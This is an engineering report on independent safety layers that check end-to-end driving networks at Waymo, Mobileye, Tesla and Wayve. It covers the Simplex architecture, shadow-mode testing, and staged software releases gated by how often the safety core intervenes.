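Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, describes a separate layer in each car that verifies the paths its driving model generates. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, adds that this layer is itself "AI-based". It checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path violates a limit or risks a collision. Waymo doesn't explain whether the car then brakes, pulls over, takes another path or does something else.

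An AI-based layer can still contain fixed rules. A network might predict where a cyclist is going, while ordinary code tests whether the car's path stays clear of the cyclist. This would fit Shirouzu's July 2026 Reuters report that Waymo combines end-to-end AI with rules, code and maps. But the network might also determine whether a path is safe, and engineers could not verify that decision with conventional proofs. Waymo does not disclose how the work is divided between the network and the code, or how large the layer is.

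The layer's independence is also uncertain. In the December description, the part of the driving model that generates the car's paths also produces "signals for trajectory validation", so at least some of the layer's information seems to come from the model it checks. Unless the layer also has its own perception, it inherits that model's errors.

As described earlier, Waymo's cars have passed stopped school buses and entered freeway construction zones. A layer that checks traffic laws should ideally have prevented both. Presumably it lacked correct information about the bus or the closed lane, or had no test for the violation.

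### Mobileye

Mobileye's published design has three parts. The Primary is a complete driving system that proposes a path, and the Guardian evaluates that path without proposing one of its own. If the Guardian rejects the path, the car follows the Fallback, another complete driving system. Mobileye presented the design in 2024 as part of its plan to reach unsupervised driving, so it is evidence of what the company intended to build but doesn't establish how cars perform on the road.

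For a yes-or-no decision such as whether to brake, the design gives the same result as the two-out-of-three sensor vote described earlier. Mobileye's example uses the camera as Primary, the radar as Guardian and the lidar as Fallback. If the camera and radar agree, the car does what they indicate, and if they disagree, it follows the lidar. A vote doesn't work for choosing a path, because three systems may propose three different ones. The Guardian avoids this by checking only whether the Primary's path is acceptable.

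A false alarm does less harm here than in a core that can only brake, because if the Guardian rejects a good path, a second driving system takes over and the car can keep moving.

This approach requires a second full driving system, which is far too large to verify the way engineers can verify a braking controller. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) proposed two completely separate systems, which would have to stay separate through every update.

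### Tesla and Wayve

Tesla relies more heavily on a single network. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, by its head of AI (Elluswamy, 2025), describes a model that turns camera video and other sensor data into the next steering and acceleration commands. Tesla used to separate perception from planning because separate parts were easier to debug. Elluswamy says it stopped partly because passing results from one to the other lost information, such as the level of uncertainty about an object.

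The same network can also predict the positions of objects and road edges, or explain a decision in words. Engineers use these outputs to find faults, and Elluswamy says they give some assurance of safety. But they are not an independent check, because an error inside the network can affect both the explanation and the steering.

In customers' Teslas, the driver supervises the software. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns that the system may not always detect pedestrians or cyclists and makes the driver responsible at all times. The robotaxis in Austin lack this check, since Elluswamy said in early 2026 that they were running without a safety driver. In his talk, he doesn't mention a separate layer that can override the network in those cars. Tesla may have one, but it hasn't disclosed the layer's size, sensing or powers.

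Wayve, a British company that licenses driving software to carmakers, also uses an end-to-end model. Shirouzu reports that the model produces a "safety map" of the traffic around the car and identifies safe paths. This explicit safety calculation apparently happens within the learned system. Nissan plans to use the software in a van in Japan by March 2028. Nissan's technology chief called Wayve's system the "most advanced" but said it was difficult to see how it makes decisions.

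### How the designs compare with a small core

| Design | Size of the checking layer | Independent sensing | Learned? | What it may override | Changes with each release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small core | Small enough to verify | Its own sensor or protected sensor data | No | Speed and braking, sometimes steering | No |
| NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz | Undisclosed | Separate perception; separate sensors undisclosed | Rules are not; perception undisclosed | The end-to-end plan | Undisclosed |
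| Waymo | Undisclosed | Uses signals from the driving model; anything else undisclosed | At least partly | Any proposed path | Undisclosed |
| Mobileye | Guardian undisclosed; Fallback is a full driving system | A different sensor for each part in the braking example | Undisclosed | The Primary's path | Undisclosed |
| Tesla | No separate layer disclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | The driver can override in customers' cars; undisclosed in robotaxis | Undisclosed |
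| Wayve | No separate layer disclosed | Undisclosed | The safety map appears to be | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

The last column matters most for software updates. A rule-based layer can change every month while a learned one stays the same for years. If a company retrains its checker along with its driving model, the checker in each new release has no operating record of its own. Waymo says it continually retrains the models that drive its cars, but it doesn't say whether this includes the validation layer.

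### The dispute over end-to-end driving

Waymo argues for a separate check mainly because of the scale at which it operates. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety standard at that scale. In the article, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, he also points out that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that a car can't hit "refresh" after a mistake.

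Suppose a network makes a harmful error once per 10 million miles. A test fleet driving 100,000 miles a week would encounter it about once every two years, and its engineers might never know the error existed. A service driving 5 million miles a week would encounter it every two weeks. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since stricter standards would favour the company with the most driving data. It also gives no figures for how its own end-to-end experiments fell short.

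Mobileye, which sells a competing system, adds that a network trained on human driving may learn common mistakes. Many drivers roll through stop signs, so a network that imitates them may too, and more data of the same kind won't correct it. A hand-written check suits this case well because a rule requiring the car to stop is easy to write.

The other side argues that most driving decisions aren't like that. Wayve's vice president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, told Shirouzu that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in unusual situations. Elluswamy cites a Tesla that crossed into the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle, with a clear view and nobody coming. A rule against crossing the line would stop the car for no good reason, but to allow the crossing, a programmer would have to decide in advance how much risk to accept in the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle.

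In another of Elluswamy's examples, a car ahead spun towards a barrier. The Tesla began braking at about 4 m/s² before the other car hit the barrier and bounced back into its lane. A simple rule that extended the other car's current path would have reacted later.

These examples are stronger arguments against hand-written planning than against a hand-written veto. A core that checks only whether the car can still avoid a collision doesn't have to decide whether a puddle is worth avoiding. It would allow the detour, and it would also let a network brake early for the spinning car. The objection is more serious for a layer that also enforces traffic laws, as Waymo's does, because safe manoeuvres sometimes break them.

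There is also some evidence that fixed rules interrupt driving too much. In simulations for *The Safety Shell*, a design based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety failed to keep the car in service whenever an object stayed in front of it, and its interventions required braking at 8 m/s². A three-channel version of the paper's own design needed such hard braking in only one kind of test, at speeds above 10 m/s. This supports Mobileye's choice of a second driving system as the fallback, but it does not support removing the check.

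End-to-end and traditional driving systems differ less than their slogans suggest. Yoshida, in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, distinguishes "monolithic" systems, trained as one piece, from "modular" ones, made of smaller networks that are still trained together. Waymo's model resembles the second kind. Training signals run through the whole model, but it also produces an explicit list of objects that another program can check. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Shirouzu that neither end-to-end nor traditional technology was safer than the other.

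### What crash rates and safety ratings can show

Waymo reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, based on more than 100 million driverless miles. This is strong evidence about the whole vehicle, but it doesn't show how much the validation layer contributes. Suppose one company's driving system makes a dangerous error once per million miles and its checker catches none of them. Another company's system makes ten times as many errors, and its checker catches 90%. Both fleets have the same crash rate, but if updates disabled both checkers, only the second fleet would become more dangerous.

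Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, argue that a good average crash rate is not enough. The human average includes crashes by drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it and still take risks that a careful driver would avoid.

The CLA's safety rating is even weaker evidence about its checking layer. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing organisation, gave the car good scores in all four areas it covered, which Mercedes-Benz's *All-new electric CLA is the safest car tested in 2025* (2026) lists as adult occupant protection, child occupant protection, protection of vulnerable road users, and safety assistance. The first two concern how well the car protects the people inside. The other two include tests of emergency braking and lane keeping, which are useful evidence about those functions but don't measure how often the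 safety stack corrects the end-to-end driving system.

*Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, describes more than 1,000 of RDW's own test runs and a comparison of data from Teslas equipped with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and recent Teslas without it. This comparison tests the whole driving system, not a layer that supervises it. Tesla's *Article 39* describes the company's own statistical comparisons as observational associations, not proof of cause. In *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*, the European Transport Safety Council asks RDW to publish evidence of benefits beyond those of the emergency braking and lane keeping that EU law already requires.

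### A test with the layer on and off

None of the company descriptions above compares results with the checking layer on and off, or gives the number of times it intervenes. The clearest published test comes from an older research project, *SafetyNet* (2021). Vitelli, Chang and colleagues at Level 5, then Toyota's self-driving division, trained a neural network on 300 hours of human driving to plan a car's path.

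Their layer checks whether the car can physically follow the proposed path, whether the path breaks traffic rules, and whether it comes too close to the predicted positions of other road users. If a check fails, the layer generates alternative paths that hold a steady speed, keep a distance from the car ahead, or stop, and picks the acceptable one closest to the network's proposal. The researchers replayed 80 hours of recorded city traffic in simulation, letting the other vehicles adjust their speed.

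| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Network alone | Network with layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Abrupt braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving much more slowly than the human had | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The layer prevented 95% of collisions and reduced abrupt braking by 92%, which suggests that rules do not necessarily make a car brake harder and more often. However, the car held back 29.5% more often, which supports one of the critics' objections. Collisions also stayed rare when the researchers put the same layer above much weaker networks, including some trained on less than 50 hours of data. This is evidence that a fixed layer can protect against a poor new version of the driving software.

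Even with the layer, the simulated car had a collision about every 217 miles, counting any approach within 5 centimetres as a collision. In one failure, the network had brought the car close to the lane boundary when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the layer couldn't restore a comfortable gap. The test also started from recorded perception data, so the layer and the network used the same object data, and the result can't show what would happen if perception missed an object.

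The team then drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The layer was in control 7.9% of the time. The team did no matching drive without the layer, and 150 miles is far too short to measure a crash rate. Even zero crashes over that distance would rule out only rates above about one per 50 miles.

*GuardAD* (2026), a newer benchmark test, evaluates a logic-based guard placed above driving systems built on language models. The guard had fewer failures of every type than SafeAuto, an earlier safeguard, and its advantage was clearest when other road users moved suddenly. Many failures remained in which the car's own decision was unsafe, even though no other road user had moved unexpectedly and the car had broken no explicit rule.

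A robotaxi company could test its safety layer by simulating, for each time the layer intervened, the next few seconds without the intervention. It could then publish how many of these simulations ended in a collision and how many interventions were unnecessary. The company can't reasonably make this comparison on the road by switching the layer off in half its cars. Waymo already has a simulator in which other road users react to the car. The results would depend on how realistic those reactions are, and they would miss any dangers the layer failed to detect.

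## Releasing new driving software under an unchanged core

Engineers originally designed Simplex to make software updates safer. In the 1990s, many factories kept outdated control software because a faulty replacement could halt production. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that turned down a better process, already proven in a pilot plant, because the last change to the control code had stopped the line. The paper's solution was to let new software run the machine while a trusted controller was ready to take over. A carmaker can release driving software in the same way, using the core's interventions to decide whether a release moves to the next stage.

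### The original upgrade procedure

The usual protection at the time was to run copies of a program on several computers and use the majority's output. Sha and colleagues point out that this makes upgrading a paradox. If only a minority of the computers get the new program, the others outvote it and the upgrade has no effect, but if a majority get it, a bug in it will make the system fail.

Simplex replaces a program in four stages:

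1. The system starts the new program alongside the old one.
2. The new program receives the same inputs and calculates commands, which the system monitors but does not carry out.
3. The system waits for the new program's output to settle.
4. It turns the old program's output off and the new program's output on.

The trusted controller can still take over after the last stage. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) derives the logic that chooses between the controllers in every sampling period. In one demonstration, a computer kept a rod balanced upright on a moving cart while audience members rewrote the control program, adding any bugs they liked. Their changes could improve the balancing but could not make the rod fall. Crenshaw (2008) explains in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* that the new program had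 control only while the rod and cart stayed within tighter limits than the trusted controller needed.

Sha set out the wider argument for a simple core in 2001, and Foo's lecture slides, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, summarise it. The argument assumes that complexity causes bugs, that extra development effort brings diminishing returns, and that budgets are finite. A formula that fits these assumptions gives the chance that a program runs for a time t without failing:

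R = exp(−kCt/E),

where C is the program's complexity, E is the effort spent on developing it, and k is a constant. Suppose a complex program has C = 1, the budget is E = 10, and kt = 1.

| How the developers spend the budget | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| One complex program | 9.5% |
| Three complex programs from separate teams, with a majority vote | 17% |
| One complex program and a core a tenth as complex, with half the budget each | 0.4% |

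Voting does worse than the single program because each team has only a third of the budget. With a budget above about 22, voting would do better, but only if the three programs fail independently, and Foo notes that no method can ensure this. The last row also assumes independent failures and a switch that always works. The design in that row does better because its core is simple. Its advantage should grow with each release, since releases add new faults to the driving system while engineers continue to test the same core.

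### Running the new version without control

In a car, the second stage of the procedure is called shadow mode or silent testing. The new driving software receives real sensor data but has no connection to the brakes or steering, while a human or an older system drives (Wang, 2021, *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*). The core could also check the new version's commands, and the car could log every command the core would have rejected. This would give the manufacturer a first estimate of the intervention rate before the new version controlled any customer's car.

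The new version should drive differently from the old one, so engineers can't wait for the two to agree. But some disagreements matter more than others. Sha and colleagues observe that different controllers tend to give similar commands when a machine is far from its target state, because any reasonable controller will push hard in the same direction. Similarly, two driving systems may choose different positions in an empty lane, but both should brake hard for a lorry standing 50 metres ahead.

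Shadow mode finds faults that earlier tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports that, in experiments with software for robots and other embodied agents, isolated tests caught 60% of the detected regressions and shadow mode caught the other 40%. Instability when the software retried a task appeared only in shadow mode, with live timing. The percentages may differ for cars, but timing faults are a known problem there too.

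The main weakness of shadow mode is that the car doesn't follow the new version's commands. Suppose the new version would brake at 2 m/s² and the old one keeps a constant speed. After three seconds, the real car is 9 metres ahead of where the new version would have put it, and 6 metres per second faster. Its sensors then record a situation that the new version would have avoided. Wang's method converts the positions of detected objects to the viewpoint of a virtual car, and replaces each virtual car with a new one after a limited time.

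Other drivers also react to the real car, not the virtual one. In *Bridging the Gap between Open Loop Tests and Statistical Validation*, Koenig, Gutbrod and colleagues (2017) start a simulation from the recorded scene and have the surrounding traffic respond to the new software according to the drivers' estimated intentions. The results therefore depend on the accuracy of those estimates. To find out how real traffic responds, the manufacturer has to let the new version drive.

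### Giving it control in a small cohort

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a limited release after shadow mode and a full release only once the team has tested rollback and monitoring. The core makes the limited release safer, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that it is no substitute for some confidence in the controller it supervises.

In traditional Simplex, once the fallback takes over, it stays in control permanently (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019, *Neural Simplex Architecture*). This suits a trial, because a trial ends at the first failure. But if a car's fallback can only brake, the car would be left stopped in its lane. If the computer can hold both versions of the driving software, the old one could drive the rest of the trip after the core has dealt with the danger. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, with a sophisticated new flight controller and a secondary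 one based on the 747's.

With both versions installed, the manufacturer could also choose remotely which one drives. *An architecture for enabling A/B experiments in automotive embedded software* (2021) describes how to divide cars into two groups by remote configuration, with one group using settings stored in the car and the other using settings from a server. If one of those settings selected which version drives, the manufacturer could compare the versions' intervention rates in similar cars during the same week, and return a car to the old version without another installation.

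### The intervention rate as a gate

Suppose the core intervenes twice per 10,000 km with the old version, and the first cohort is 1,000 cars that each drive 40 km a day. In a week they cover 280,000 km, so the manufacturer should expect 56 interventions if the new version is no worse. Chance alone gives this count a standard deviation of √56, or about 7.5.

If the manufacturer accepts a 1% risk of stopping a harmless update, the rule is to stop at 75 or more interventions. The table shows how this limit and the chance of catching a worse version depend on cohort size.

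| Cars | Expected count in a week | Stop at | Chance of stopping if the rate is 25% higher | If it is 50% higher | If it has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.6 | 13 | 3% | 8% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 56 | 75 | 29% | 85% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 560 | 617 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A cohort of 1,000 is therefore large enough to detect a version that doubles the rate, but will probably miss a 25% increase. The next cohort, ten times as large, will almost certainly detect the 25% increase.

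These figures assume that interventions are independent, but a misaligned sensor or an unusual junction can cause several in a row. If interventions always came in pairs, the limit of 75 would stop about 4% of harmless updates instead of 1%. It is safer to base the limit on the week-to-week variation observed with the old version, and to count affected cars as well as interventions.

The number of interventions also depends on the core, because the region it classifies as recoverable is usually smaller than the true recoverable region. A new version that drives closer to the edge of the core's region may trigger more interventions without being more dangerous. Engineers should therefore review recordings before rejecting the release, and keep the rollout paused during the review.

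The number of interventions can also stay the same while they become more serious. A version that causes fewer gentle corrections but more emergency stops could pass the gate, so the manufacturer needs a separate, lower limit on hard braking by the core.

### Why interventions reveal a problem sooner than crashes

A dangerous command causes a crash only if the core fails to correct it and nobody else avoids the collision. Suppose one intervention in 20 prevents a crash, and the core fails in one such case out of 100. The old version's 56 interventions a week in a cohort of 1,000 cars would correspond to about 0.028 crashes a week, or one every 36 weeks. If the new version doubled the rates of both interventions and crashes, the first crash would still come after 18 weeks on average, and a single crash wouldn't show that the rate had changed. But the intervention count would almost certainly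 exceed its limit in the first week.

In this example, the cohort has to drive 2,000 times as far to record a given number of crashes as to record the same number of interventions. Counting interventions instead of crashes helps only if the two rise together, which the manufacturer can check against earlier releases.

### How a new version can pass the gate and still be dangerous

**The fault may lie outside the core's checks.** As Crenshaw points out, Simplex can protect only the safety properties it monitors. A core that checks for collisions won't intervene if the car runs a red light at an empty junction or blocks an ambulance. The core can also hide a decline in the driving system, because when it corrects an error, passengers may notice only a brief jolt and the crash rate hardly changes. The rollout still needs its other gates, including those for complaints and traffic violations.

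**The new version may rely on the core for routine braking.** *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that if a filter keeps a driving policy safe, developers can train the policy without teaching it about safety and still reach the best performance possible within the safety limits. The proof assumes that the filter never fails, which makes this approach risky for a car. Suppose a core fails once in 10,000 interventions. At two interventions per 10,000 km, it fails once per 50 million km. If the new version approaches every queue too fast and needs 100 interventions per 10,000 km, the core fails once per million km.

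An intervention gate would stop such a sudden increase, but small increases in reliance on the core could pass if the manufacturer compared each version only with the previous one. The manufacturer should also compare each version with a fixed earlier one and test it in simulation with the core switched off.

Training can also reduce the software's reliance on the core. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robot policies train with the same filter they will have when deployed, and learn to avoid unnecessary overrides. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) found that training with a filter improved performance and reduced rapid switching of commands. Whether a car's software learns to avoid triggering the core or to rely on it presumably depends on how heavily training penalizes each intervention.

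**A change in driving style can invalidate the core's assumptions.** Suppose the tyres can supply 8 m/s² of combined braking and cornering acceleration, and the core assumes that it can always brake at 6 m/s². The old version never cornered at more than 3 m/s², which left √(8² − 3²), or 7.4 m/s², for braking. The new version corners at 6 m/s², which leaves 5.3 m/s². The core's guarantee no longer holds in bends, even though the core hasn't changed. The core should enforce a limit on cornering too, and release tests should check each new version against the full list of assumptions.

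**A low intervention count may mean the core is failing to detect hazards.** If the cohort reports 20 interventions instead of 56, the new version may be excellent, or the update may have disrupted the core's sensor data. Crenshaw notes that the pendulum's trusted controller could not have prevented a fall caused by a faulty sensor. The gate should therefore also have a lower limit. A count of 38 or fewer would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so it should trigger an investigation.

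A more direct test is to compare the core's detections with the driving system's. Whenever the driving system brakes for a stopped vehicle, the core's own sensor should have detected that vehicle too. Such braking happens many times a day, so the manufacturer can discover within hours that a core is failing to detect vehicles, without waiting for the driving system to make a mistake.

### Which updates should take which route

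None of the standards or studies discussed here fully specifies which updates should take which release route. The division below is an inference from how the two safeguards work and where they fail.

| Update | Delivery | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software under the core | Over the air | Shadow mode, then a small cohort, then wider stages with an intervention gate |
| The core | Workshop where practical; over the air with an automatic brake test if urgent | Full re-verification, a trial alongside the old core, then long stages |
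| Brake and steering control units | Over the air only if the unit keeps a second copy of its software; otherwise workshop | Tests of rare manoeuvres, small cohorts and a pause at the first credible report of a failure |
| Sensor calibration | Workshop if someone has to measure the sensor's direction; otherwise over the air | The core's slow stages if the core uses that sensor |

Driving software can change most often because the core in each car limits the harm a bad version can do. The core does not protect against bad updates to the brake and steering units because it depends on them. For these units, how quickly an update is rolled out matters more than how it is delivered, since a workshop check is unlikely to reveal a rare brake fault.

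An error in a seemingly minor calibration change can give the driving system and the core wrong measurements at the same time if they share a sensor.

Some updates belong in more than one row. The cyclist update from the earlier example needs new software in both the camera and the brake unit. If the manufacturer releases them together, the whole package should follow the brake unit's slower route. Or it can first release brake software that can read both the old and the new camera messages, then release the camera software once the brake software has proved reliable. Later camera updates can go out quickly, as long as they don't need another change to the brake software.

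The core also affects whether to stage an urgent fix. In the earlier example with the rarer cyclist defect, staging was better because it led to 0.1 expected injuries, compared with 0.2 for an immediate release. Suppose those cars have a core that would prevent nine in ten of the injuries from a faulty fix. The expected injuries from an immediate release fall to 0.02, while those from waiting stay at 0.1 if that figure already counts only injuries that the core failed to prevent. The manufacturer should then release the fix to everyone at once. If the fix is in the brake unit, the core doesn't reduce the risk, and staging is still better.
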